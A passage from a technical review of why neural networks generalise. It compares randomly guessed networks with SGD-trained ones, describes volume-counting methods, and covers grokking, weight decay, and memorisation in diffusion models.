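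That result depended on how the researchers matched the networks. Larger weights alone can lower the loss, so the researchers rescaled every layer to a standard size before measuring the loss. They then compared guessed networks with trained ones only when both fell within the same narrow range of this normalised loss. In slides about the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does much better without this matching, because most guessed networks have higher losses. A low normalised loss means a wide margin, so the matching removes any advantage that SGD gains by widening the margin.

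Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem with the starting weights. Weights between −1 and 1 are large for this network and produce large outputs, so once SGD classifies the training images correctly, the loss is close to zero, the gradients are tiny, and training practically stops while the margin is still narrow. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, with 2,000 networks for each method. From the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With the usual He initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by a positive constant leaves the classification unchanged.

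Guessing labels at random would score about 50% here, so guessed networks achieve about 33 of the 46 percentage points between chance and well-tuned SGD. The architecture alone accounts for those 33 points, and the optimiser accounts for the remaining 13 or so.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, but SGD still improved almost all of them, and they ended up about as accurate as networks trained from an ordinary start. Plain SGD had much more difficulty improving the networks that Liu and colleagues first trained on random labels, so a typical network found by guessing is evidently a less damaging start than a deliberately bad one.

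### Width and depth in the guessing experiments

Chiang and colleagues reported that networks found by random guessing improve as they get wider. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the normalised loss, which is not comparable between networks of different widths. When they used a normalisation based on how quickly the output changes with the input, the trend reversed within each range of losses. They therefore relied mainly on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

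Peleg and Hein found that, by that measure, wider networks did better when trained with SGD, while guessed networks stayed about the same. The probability that a random network fits the training images also stayed constant as width grew. These results held for LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, on digits and on photographs of birds and ships. SGD also reached wider margins in wider networks. Even the narrowest network generalised well when they trained it on 400 images, so good weights for the small training set existed at that width, but SGD found them only with more data.

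Adding layers made networks found by random guessing less accurate, while networks trained by gradient descent either got worse too or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture because it appears even without training. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, and their training sets had at most 32 images.

### Volume estimates with more data

Researchers can study larger training sets by estimating how much of parameter space gives each combination of training and test performance, instead of sampling random networks until one fits. The logarithm of this volume is called entropy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reports estimates for a small fully connected network separating points on a spiral. Among parameter settings with no training errors, those that filled the most volume had very high test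 accuracy, and this accuracy was higher in deeper networks.

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used methods from molecular simulation to extend this approach to four tasks. At low training loss, the networks that filled the most volume generally did better on new data than those trained with SGD. In the version published in 2026, Yang and colleagues add that the advantage is larger in narrower networks. In one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough. The comparison also differs slightly from guess and check, because it matches networks by training loss and does not require them to classify every example correctly.

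Gradient descent can even find solutions that generalise much worse than typical networks with the same training loss. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports that in grokking, or delayed generalisation, generalising solutions have a larger volume advantage than in the four earlier tasks. It compares the weights getting trapped in a memorising solution to a liquid cooling so fast that it becomes glass. An experimental optimiser based on the volume-estimation method eliminated the delay and found generalising solutions with large norms. In this case the volume view predicts the better solution, and reaching it doesn't require a preference for small norms.

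### Counting networks with a random walk

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggested that the results conflict because the experiments used different amounts of data. They tested amounts in between, using training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from the ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Every weight in their networks is either +1 or −1, so measuring volume means counting weight settings. Their base network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings.

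Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. Settings that fit all the training images are far too rare to find by drawing at random. Pakman and colleagues instead estimated g with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics that samples rare combinations of A and Q as often as common ones.

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), set a factor f to e (about 2.718), and start from some network.
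2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically three to nine, and measure the new network's accuracies, A′ and Q′.
3. Move to the new network with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). Otherwise, stay at the old one.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair by f, and add one to that pair's count of visits.
5. When every pair has had at least about 80% of the average number of visits, reset the counts and replace f with its square root. Stop when ln f has fallen to 2⁻¹⁷, which takes 17 such reductions.

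Suppose one pair contains a million times as many networks as another. A walk that accepted every move would visit the common pair about a million times as often as the rare one. With accurate estimates, the walk accepts a move from the rare pair to the common one only once in a million attempts, so the visits even out. If the estimate for a pair is too low, the walk visits that pair too often, and step 4 raises the estimate. These corrections get smaller as f shrinks.

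Among networks that fit every training image, g falls steeply on both sides of its peak, so guess and check would almost certainly give the test accuracy at the peak. To keep the calculation manageable, Pakman and colleagues confined the walk to networks with at most five training errors and to a window of test accuracy around the peak, which they located in trial runs. Several walks covered overlapping parts of this window and exchanged networks. The longest calculation still took 645 hours and nearly a billion steps per walk.

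### How far the gap closes

The table gives test accuracy for the base network. Pakman and colleagues trained it with a version of gradient descent adapted to binary weights, combined with Adam, on either the full training set or random batches.

| Data | Training images | Typical fitting network | Full-batch training | Random batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
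| | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, full-batch training's lead shrinks from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5 as the training set grows from 30 images to 600. The counts also become more concentrated around their peak, so random networks that fit the training data differ less from one another. The lead shrinks in most of the other comparisons too, but in a deeper network on MNIST it grows from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600.

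Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. But the size of the change depends on how it is measured. Both methods approach 100% accuracy on MNIST, which by itself narrows the gap between them in percentage points. With 30 training images, a typical network that fits them makes 1.7 times as many errors there as one trained by full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 it makes 2.2 times as many. That ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4 on Fashion-MNIST, and it also falls on MNIST when the comparison is with gradient descent on random batches. On MNIST, a typical network that fits 600 images is still less accurate than one trained by full-batch descent on 300.

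Full-batch training did better than random batches in 16 of the 18 comparisons across all the networks, so batch noise cannot explain why training beats guessing here. Wider random networks did slightly better than the base network in five of six cases, whereas Peleg and Hein found almost no effect of width on guessing. Depth had mixed effects.

Three sizes of training set are too few to show whether the gap eventually closes or levels off, and 600 images are only 1% of MNIST's training set. The binary weights may also exaggerate the optimiser's advantage. In *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks* (2021), Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues analysed a network with fixed random hidden units and trainable binary output weights. Using non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, they found that nearly all solutions that fit the training data exactly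 are isolated and generalise poorly, even when the network is heavily overparameterised. Efficient algorithms instead find exponentially rarer regions where solutions are densely packed and generalise well. *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023) reports that algorithms also find atypical solutions in other binary models.

With continuous weights, a network that classifies every training example correctly by a positive margin is never completely isolated, because a small enough change to the weights leaves all its answers the same. The completely isolated solutions of binary networks, which are the most extreme kind of bad solution, therefore have no exact counterpart in networks with continuous weights. These networks can still have many bad solutions with small volumes around them, so the results for binary weights do not show how random guessing would compare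 with gradient descent when weights are continuous.

### Why guessing fails in wide factorised models

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that random guessing finds the same kind of solution as gradient descent for some network shapes but not others. The paper studies matrix factorisation, in which the width k is the inner dimension and the depth d is the number of weight matrices multiplied together.

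The first theorem covers networks with linear units or with units such as tanh, whose output changes sign when the input does. As the width k grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing a single random network and ignoring the training data. For Gaussian weights, the difference between the two methods shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

The 2×2 table with three known entries of 1 shows the reason. In a product AB, each entry of the table is a sum of k terms, and each term is the product of one weight from A and one from B. If k = 1, the table has rank 1, so the missing entry has to be 1. As k grows, the entries behave increasingly like independent Gaussian variables, even though those in the same row or column share weights. When k is very large, the known entries therefore contain almost no information about the missing one. If the weights are scaled so that each entry has a variance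 of 1, the missing entry in a random product that fits the three known entries then has only a 4.8% chance of being between 0.9 and 1.1, the same as if no entries were known.

Gradient descent does not have this problem if it starts from small weights. When the product has two linear factors, an earlier theorem that Alexander and colleagues use for comparison guarantees that gradient descent recovers the table with high probability at any width. The guarantee requires each measurement to combine many entries, so it does not cover tables with individual entries missing. Alexander and colleagues believe the theorems together give the first proof that gradient descent can generalise better than guess and check.

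This does not contradict the guarantee that Buzaglo and colleagues proved for wide students with narrow teachers. That guarantee requires more examples as the student gets wider, but a table has a fixed number of entries, so the guarantee does not cover a student that is wide enough.

The width theorem also depends on the inputs. Each column of the table is the network's output for an input with a single 1, and no two of these inputs overlap. In very wide random networks of this kind, the outputs for two inputs are related only if the inputs overlap. Images of the same digit do overlap, so a network that fits one is more likely to classify another correctly. This would explain why Peleg and Hein's guessed classifiers stayed well above chance as they became wider.

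The theorem also does not rule out that, at any given width, guess and check would generalise with a strict enough threshold on the training loss, because it keeps that threshold fixed as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues ruled this out only under much stronger assumptions.

### Why guessing succeeds in deep factorised models

The second theorem covers products of many Gaussian matrices, with no nonlinear units between them, rescaled so that the product has norm 1. If the true table has rank 1 and the measurements combine its entries suitably, the probability that guess and check fails to generalise shrinks at least as fast as 1/d.

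Multiplying random matrices stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound. For 2×2 Gaussian matrices, each additional factor typically halves the smaller singular value relative to the larger one. After ten factors, the smaller is roughly a thousandth of the larger, so the product is almost rank 1 before any data is used. Most products that fit the measurements are then close to the true table. For example, if three entries of a 2×2 table are known to be 1, the fourth must be close to 1 for the table to be almost rank 1.

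Experiments on 5×5 tables with 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. At depth two, guess and check got worse as the width grew, until it did no better than chance, while gradient descent did well at every width. At width five, guess and check approached the performance of gradient descent as the depth increased to ten. The same trends appeared with leaky ReLU units, which pass on a fraction of each negative input, although gradient descent did less well with them. The theorems do not cover these units. Guess and check could not be run with ordinary ReLU units because it needed too many draws.

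The depth theorem covers a case that favours the volume explanation, because the true table has rank 1, the structure that deep random products produce. It gives no guarantee for a true table of rank 3. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) gives an upper bound on the number of examples that random solutions need to generalise. Guess-and-check experiments on three deep linear networks, with 1,000 random near-fits for each, were consistent with the bound. With enough data, such models can generalise without an optimiser, though an optimiser may still help when there is less data.

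### A decisive measurement on larger networks

In the image experiments, randomly sampled networks that fit the training data do much better than chance on unseen images, so the optimiser is not the only thing that prevents memorisation. But when data are scarce, well-tuned training finds better solutions than a typical random sample, so the volume of parameter space that solutions occupy does not fully explain its success either. It is not yet known whether this advantage persists in ordinary networks trained on ordinary amounts of data.

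To answer this question, researchers would have to estimate the distribution of test accuracy among continuous-weight networks that fit tens of thousands of examples, counting each network by its probability under the usual initialisation distribution. They would then compare the peak of this distribution with SGD's accuracy as the amount of data and the network width increase. The ratio of the random networks' error rate to SGD's should approach 1 if volume is the explanation, and stay clearly above 1 if the optimiser is. Repeating the comparison at equal margins would show how much of any remaining advantage comes from SGD widening the margin.

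Measuring the volume around a single trained network is easier but not enough. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates that volume using the distribution of starting weights, which avoids the infinite volumes that rescaling can produce. But as Fan and colleagues point out, a class of solutions can fill most of the space even if each of its basins is small, if there are enough of them. The estimate therefore has to cover all the solutions with a given test accuracy. One way to check such an estimate would be to run the sampling twice, starting once from a structured solution and once from a memorising one. If the two runs settled at different test accuracies, neither would have explored enough of the space to answer the question.

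## Whether a network that has memorised will move to the structured solution

Starting from a memorising solution also helps test why ordinary training produces networks that generalise. If networks generalise only because they learn simple functions first, a network that has already memorised its training data should keep that solution, because it has no errors left to learn from. If training tends towards a certain kind of end state, such as one with small weights, the network should move to the structured solution. Some networks do move, often long after they have fitted the training data, and researchers disagree about the cause.

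### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered this delayed generalisation and named it in *Grokking*. They trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network fitted the training half in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely rose before step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step one million.

Less training data lengthened the delay between memorising and generalising. When the task was to compose permutations of five objects and the training set held 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. For the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised the training data but did not generalise within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table.

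A run in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) hints that a network may still be relying on memorised answers during the delay. Manir and Rupa trained a network with two hidden layers on 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. It fitted them by step 1,000 and passed 99% accuracy on the held-out pairs at step 33,000. For thousands of steps in between, its held-out accuracy stayed near 20%, compared with 1% for guessing. The network adds the learned codes for its two inputs, so it has to give (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer. About a fifth of the held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set, so memorising the training pairs would be enough to score about 20%.

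The timing also depends on chance. Of five runs with different random starts, three generalised within 35,000 steps and one took 212,000. The fifth had not generalised after 400,000.

### The circle algorithm grows before accuracy jumps

Nanda and colleagues used their analysis of the circle algorithm to study a network during the delay. Their transformer generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data. They knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could measure the loss of earlier versions in two ways. They kept only those frequencies to test how well the circle algorithm worked by itself, and removed them to test how well the network did without it.

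Both measures changed steadily long before held-out accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. The network first memorises the training data, then forms the circle algorithm over a long period, and finally goes through a cleanup in which weight decay removes the memorised answers. The jump happens during the cleanup, when the algorithm is already in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely.

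Held-out accuracy can jump suddenly even when the structured solution grows steadily. Suppose the memorising part of a network gives some wrong answer a score of 10 on every held-out pair, while the circle algorithm gives the right answer a score that rises slowly from zero. Accuracy is 0% until the right answer's score passes 10, and 100% afterwards. If the cleanup lowers the wrong answer's score at the same time, the jump happens sooner.

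The steady growth is also evidence against an earlier suggestion that SGD moves randomly among zero-loss solutions until it finds one that generalises. Nanda and colleagues trained on all the data at every step, so there was no batch noise to cause such random movement.

### Weight decay favours the solution that needs less weight

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose a four-step explanation of why a network that has memorised would move to the structured solution. They define a circuit as a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into scores, and call it efficient if it produces large scores from small weights.

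1. Cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the scores up, which takes larger weights, while weight decay shrinks the weights. Training settles where these two effects balance.
2. One network can contain both a memorising circuit and a structured one, and their scores add up.
3. If the structured circuit is more efficient, moving weight to it from the memorising circuit lowers the total of loss and weight penalty.
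4. The memorising circuit develops faster, so it dominates at first. The structured circuit grows slowly and then replaces it.

Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are enough by simulating two fixed tables of scores, each with an adjustable strength. The structured table started to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then displaced the memorising one. When they made the structured table less efficient, it never grew. When they let both tables grow equally fast, there was no delay.

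The memorising circuit needs more weight for each added example, but the circuit that follows the rule does not. Only the memorising circuit should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows, and at some critical data size the two should be equally efficient.

The two hand-built networks for addition modulo 31 with squared hidden units provide a numerical illustration. The circle algorithm needed squared weights of 324 for the correct answer to lead each of its 30 rivals by 1, and the lookup table needed 2.38 for each training pair. Call this cost P. Scores in these networks grow as the cube of the weights, so a lead of m costs P × m^(2/3), and the quantity to minimise is

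ln(1 + 30e^(−m)) + (λ/2) P m^(2/3),

where λ is the strength of weight decay. With λ = 0.0001, the best each design can do is as follows.

| Design | Training pairs | P | Best lead | Loss plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle algorithm | any number | 324 | 8.6 | 0.074 |
| Lookup table | 577 | 1,374 | 7.1 | 0.278 |
| Lookup table | 80 | 190 | 9.2 | 0.045 |

The circle algorithm has the lower total with 577 pairs, and the lookup table has the lower total with 80. The totals are equal at about 136 pairs for any value of λ, because at that number both designs need the same weight to produce a given lead.

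### Sliding back to memorisation

Varma and colleagues tested these ideas on one-layer transformers, mostly with addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels to measure how large the weights must be to memorise, and compared them with networks whose scores came almost entirely from the circle algorithm, the structured solution. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while the structured networks did not. The results varied considerably between random starts, probably because the frequencies a network uses affect how large its weights must be.

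They also predicted that a network would lose the structured solution if its training set became too small. They trained networks on the full table until they were completely accurate, then continued training on only part of it. Accuracy on the removed pairs stayed high if the remaining set was above a certain size, but fell to near zero if it was smaller, a reversal they call ungrokking. This threshold was almost the same for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts. They also ran tests on nine other tasks.

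The theory allows, but does not require, a network to end up with a mixture of both circuits near the critical size. In 200 runs trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, at least six networks ended with intermediate accuracy on held-out pairs, such as 83%. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of passes before generalising fully, so some of the six might also have generalised with more training.

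The best evidence that weight decay selects the end state is ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the general solution returns to memorising when it is trained further on a smaller training set. A network that computes addition correctly already fits every pair in the smaller set, so a preference for learning simple functions first doesn't explain the change. The network still moves to memorisation, which needs smaller weights than computing addition once there are few enough pairs to memorise.

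### Movement along the zero-loss set

Since the zero-loss solutions form a continuous surface, a network can move from one to another without making training errors. Musat (2025) worked out the direction of this movement in *The Geometry of Grokking*. Training lowers L(θ) + λ|θ|², where L is the sum of squared errors.

1. Gradient flow never increases this total. A network that starts at a zero-loss solution θ₀ therefore keeps L(θ) at or below λ|θ₀|². If λ is small enough, it stays as close to the zero-loss surface as we like.
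2. For almost every set of training answers, the surface is smooth, with no points where it crosses itself.
3. Close to the surface, the gradient of L is almost at right angles to it. The cosine of its angle with any direction along the surface is less than a constant times the distance from the surface. The training errors thus hold the network near the surface but hardly move it along.
4. Weight decay supplies the remaining movement, which is approximately

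dθ/dt = −2λPθ,

where P now stands for the projection that keeps only the part of θ lying along the surface. This direction reduces the norm fastest while the loss stays at zero.

The proof assumes that the network has at least as many parameters as there are training answers, that its function is smooth in its weights, and that it has already fitted the data perfectly. It also assumes infinitely small training steps and a weight decay that tends to zero. It does not cover cross-entropy loss or ReLU networks, which are not smooth everywhere.

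Musat illustrates the result with a model that learns to add from a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its weights start at (−1, 1). Training quickly moves them to about (0, 2), which fits the example, but the output then depends only on the second number. Weight decay then moves the weights slowly along the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 towards (1, 1), which adds any two numbers correctly. During this slow phase the weights are approximately 1 − e^(−2λt) and 1 + e^(−2λt). The squared error on new inputs falls by a factor of 100 in about 1.15/λ, so halving the weight decay doubles this time.

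Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a closely related theorem that includes the initial fitting. With very small weight decay, training first follows nearly the same path as it would without any. After a time of order 1/λ, it starts to drift along the surface towards smaller norms. As in the margin theorems, the drift leads only to stationary points, so it may not reach the smallest norm. The theorem also does not guarantee better answers on new inputs, because that depends on whether the solutions with small norms are the structured ones.

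In table completion, models that have memorised often move to the structured solution. Boursier and colleagues trained a factorised model on half the entries of a 20×20 table of rank 3. They started from large weights, which Woodworth and colleagues had found to lead to memorising. The model fitted the known entries by about time 1. From about time 100, all but three of its singular values started to shrink towards zero, and by time 10,000 it had recovered the missing entries.

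Musat also simulated the slow phase alone for addition modulo 37. At every step, the simulation recalculated the output layer to fit the training pairs exactly, so the hidden layer's updates depended only on the norm. Held-out accuracy was no better than guessing for 500 steps and reached 100% after about 2,000, and the hidden layer arranged the numbers in circles. This is strong evidence that reducing the norm is enough to turn a memorising solution into the structured one. It also fits Sager and colleagues' finding that learning rules that never generalised kept large weights in directions that did not affect the training answers.

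### How long the move takes

If drift along the surface causes the delay, the number of training steps it lasts should be proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the step size. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived this rule for linear models, with an extra factor for momentum, and found that the delay in modular addition followed it. But the rule can hold only over a limited range. The table shows results from *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) for modular arithmetic with modulus 97, with ten runs at each setting.

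| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average step at which they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | |
| 0.01 | 0 | |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 | |

Increasing weight decay tenfold, from 0.1 to 1.0, made networks generalise about six times as fast. Runs with less weight decay may have ended before the networks could generalise. Weight decay above 1.0 interferes with learning. In the modulo 31 illustration, a network with all its weights at zero has the lowest total once λ exceeds about 0.0075. The useful range differs between networks. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a model with 12,000 parameters learned addition modulo 10 in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% with a decay of 0.1, and none with a decay of 1.0.

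Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, compared more settings at once. Of 384 combinations of task, width, data, step size and weight decay, 356 runs finished and 297 of these generalised within 150,000 steps. The time to generalise was roughly proportional to

H^(−0.27) × D^(−2.04) × η^(−0.50) × λ^(−0.64),

where H is the network's width and D is the fraction of the table used for training. Doubling the data cut the time to about a quarter. Doubling weight decay cut it by 36%, doubling the step size by 29%, and doubling the width by only 17%. The formula explained 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the time.

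The exponents for η and λ are closer to zero than the −1 that drift along the surface implies. This may be partly because the fit leaves out runs that had not generalised by step 150,000, and weak weight decay produces most of the slow runs. The measured time also includes the initial memorising. Kataria conjectures that memorising solutions are stable below a weight decay of about 1, but the data do not support a strict boundary there. Only 192 of the combinations had a decay of 1 or more, so at least 105 of the runs that generalised had less.

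Kataria also tracked the weight norm in 20 runs. Fourteen had a clear delay between memorising and generalising, and in all fourteen the norm fell during that delay, typically to 42% of its earlier value. The speed of the fall predicted how long the delay would last, but the norm at the time of memorising did not.

### Networks too small to memorise first

Generalisation is delayed only if a network memorises first, and some networks never do so even though they could. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers of many sizes on half of the modular division table. They also trained the transformers on random answers to measure how long it takes to memorise the same amount of data.

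The time a network took to memorise the training answers depended mainly on f, the fraction of its storage capacity that they would fill. Memorising took about 12 × e^(11.1f) passes through the data, with a capacity of about 0.785 bits per parameter. The training answers for division modulo 113 amount to about 43,000 bits. By this formula, a network with 138,000 parameters would take about 1,000 passes to memorise them, while one with 552,000 would take about 37. The time taken to generalise also fell as networks grew, but less steeply.

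Small networks therefore learned the rule before they could memorise the training data, so they showed no delay, while larger ones memorised first. The size at which learning the rule and memorising took equally long predicted well where consistent grokking began, though with a systematic offset. Extrapolating both curves, Song and Ye predicted that above a modulus of about 168 no network of any size would show the delay consistently. At moduli of 197 and 199, no size they tried showed the delay in all ten runs.

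The order of learning thus determines whether a network passes through a memorising solution, even if weight decay determines where it ends up.

### Removing weight decay after generalisation

In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) tested whether weight decay is still necessary once a network has generalised. Across four types of task, all 24 runs with weight decay generalised and none of the 24 without it did. Xu then continued training a transformer that had learned to track how deeply brackets are nested, under different settings. With the original weight decay, its accuracy on new sequences was 98.2% and its weight norm was 15.3. Without weight decay, accuracy was 97.3%, although the norm rose to 40.4.

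Xu concludes that weight decay causes the network to compress after it generalises, but does not cause it to generalise. However, weight decay determined whether the network generalised or memorised in all the original runs, so the experiment shows only that a network can keep a structured solution without weight decay and with much larger weights. This is consistent with the picture of movement along a surface, since nothing pushes the network back towards memorising when there is no weight decay.

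### Late generalisation without weight decay

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used plain Adam without it in their million-step run, which was meant to show how late generalisation can begin. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent has its own tendency towards small norms, which works in the same direction as weight decay but more slowly. This is plausible with cross-entropy loss, because the margin can keep growing.

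Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer a different explanation. A network that starts in the kernel regime first fits the training data using its initial features, then later leaves that regime and develops features that suit the rule. The delay should occur when the initial features suit the task badly, the network changes its features slowly, and there is enough data to learn the rule but not so much that the network must learn it to fit the training set.

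Kumar and colleagues' main example is a two-layer network that learns the square of one weighted sum of D inputs. With fixed starting features, this takes on the order of D² examples, but a network that adapts its features needs only on the order of D. For D = 100, that is 10,000 examples against 100, ignoring constants. With an amount of data in between, the network first fits the training set in a way that works poorly on new inputs, then improves on them later. They used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the weight norm rose during training. They found the same for addition modulo 23 with 90% of the pairs in the training set.

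To change how quickly features develop, they multiplied the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change. A large constant lengthened the delay without any change to the starting weights, and a small one removed it. The same adjustment controlled the delay for handwritten digits and for the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules and attributed it to the size of the weights. Slow feature development could also explain their results, because large starting weights keep a network in the kernel regime too.

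### What keeps training going

Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking with a regression loss such as squared error requires weight decay. Experiments by Kumar and colleagues seem to contradict this, probably because Boursier and colleagues consider a network that reaches zero loss, at which point training stops unless there is weight decay. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, the network's early fit to the training data was imperfect, so the remaining errors could continue to change the features.

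*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) makes this distinction exact in a small model. Each of n examples has a label y of +1 or −1, one useful input equal to εy, and d random inputs unrelated to the label. The model's output is uv times the useful input plus a weighted sum of the random ones. If d is larger than n, the model can fit every label exactly using only the random inputs. Without weight decay, learning then stops and accuracy on new examples stays at chance.

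If d is smaller than n, the random inputs can classify most or all of the training examples correctly but cannot bring the squared loss to zero. A fraction q of the squared labels remains unexplained, on average 1 − d/n. These errors slowly strengthen the useful part. Once the random part has adjusted, its contribution θ = εuv follows

dθ/dt = 2εqθ(1 − θ),

which grows from a small start to 1. With 400 examples and 360 random inputs, q is about 0.1. A weak useful input, with small ε, makes the growth slower still. The model therefore generalises late without any weight decay.

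Weight decay can even prevent generalisation here. With strength λ, the useful part ends at 1 − λ/(εq), or at zero if that is negative. For ε = 0.01 and q = 0.1, a weight decay of 0.001 is enough to eliminate it. This happens because weight decay favours the more efficient solution, meaning the one that needs less weight, and here that is memorisation. Using the rule requires uv = 100, so u² + v² is at least 200, while the random inputs fit about nine tenths of the squared labels with squared weights of about 9.

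### Observations that separate the explanations

A late change of features cannot explain every case of grokking, because the model that learned addition from one example has no features to change. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) also reports grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that uses no neural network.

A falling norm isn't necessary either, since the norm rose in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), a network that learned modular addition with an explicit penalty on the absolute values of its weights also generalised late while the sum of its squared weights increased. The penalty used in training seems to matter, rather than the squared norm in particular. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes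 the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalisation as unclear.

The output-scale experiments favour the feature explanation for the length of the delay. Multiplying all scores by the same constant can remove the delay without changing which circuit is more efficient. Varma and colleagues do not explain why structured circuits develop slowly, and slow feature learning is a good candidate. *Position* (2025) accordingly treats grokking as the result of a badly chosen start, which researchers can avoid by using smaller starting weights or larger target values.

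Ungrokking supports the efficiency explanation for a network's final solution. A network that has generalised has already learned the right features, so a delay in learning them can't explain why it stops using them when the training set shrinks. The delay also can't explain why the critical data size is the same for different strengths of weight decay. The two explanations are compatible for networks trained with weight decay, because the speed of feature learning affects how long the network takes to build the structured solution, while the amount of weight each solution needs determines which one it ends up with.

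## What happens when only memorisation reaches the lowest loss

When the training labels are all correct, the underlying rule and memorisation can fit the data equally well, so a network that generalises may have reached the lowest loss by learning the rule. When some labels are wrong, or when a network has to generate new images, the rule has a higher training loss than memorisation, so a network that follows only the rule has not reached the lowest loss.

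Results about norm, margin and volume mostly compare solutions that fit the data equally well, so they can explain why training reached one minimum rather than another, but not why it stopped before reaching any. The order of learning can explain such an early stop, because a network that learns the rule first may run out of training time, or get stuck, before it memorises the data.

### Why an ideal denoiser copies its training images

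A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step. During training, the network receives training images mixed with Gaussian noise and learns to predict the noise, which amounts to estimating the clean image. Write the noisy image as z = ax + σε, where x is a training image, ε is the noise, and a and σ set the proportions. The estimate with the lowest squared error on the training set is

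x̂(z) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−|z − axᵢ|²/(2σ²)),

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. It is an average of the training images, weighted by how likely each one is to have produced z.

Suppose each image is a single number, the training set contains only 0 and 1, and a is close to 1. For z = 0.4 and a noise level of σ = 1, the estimate is 0.475, a blend of the two. At σ = 0.1, the weight on 0 is about 22,000 times the weight on 1, so the estimate is almost exactly 0. If the true data were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the right estimate would still be near 0.4. Generation ends at low noise levels, where the ideal denoiser pulls every sample onto a training image. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) that this copying is inevitable unless the number of training images grows exponentially with their dimension.

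In diffusion training, unlike classification, the lowest loss is above zero because no model can predict random noise perfectly. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, also stress that a classifier can store its training labels and still answer new inputs correctly, whereas a diffusion model that has fully memorised its training set produces only copies.

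### When diffusion models start to copy

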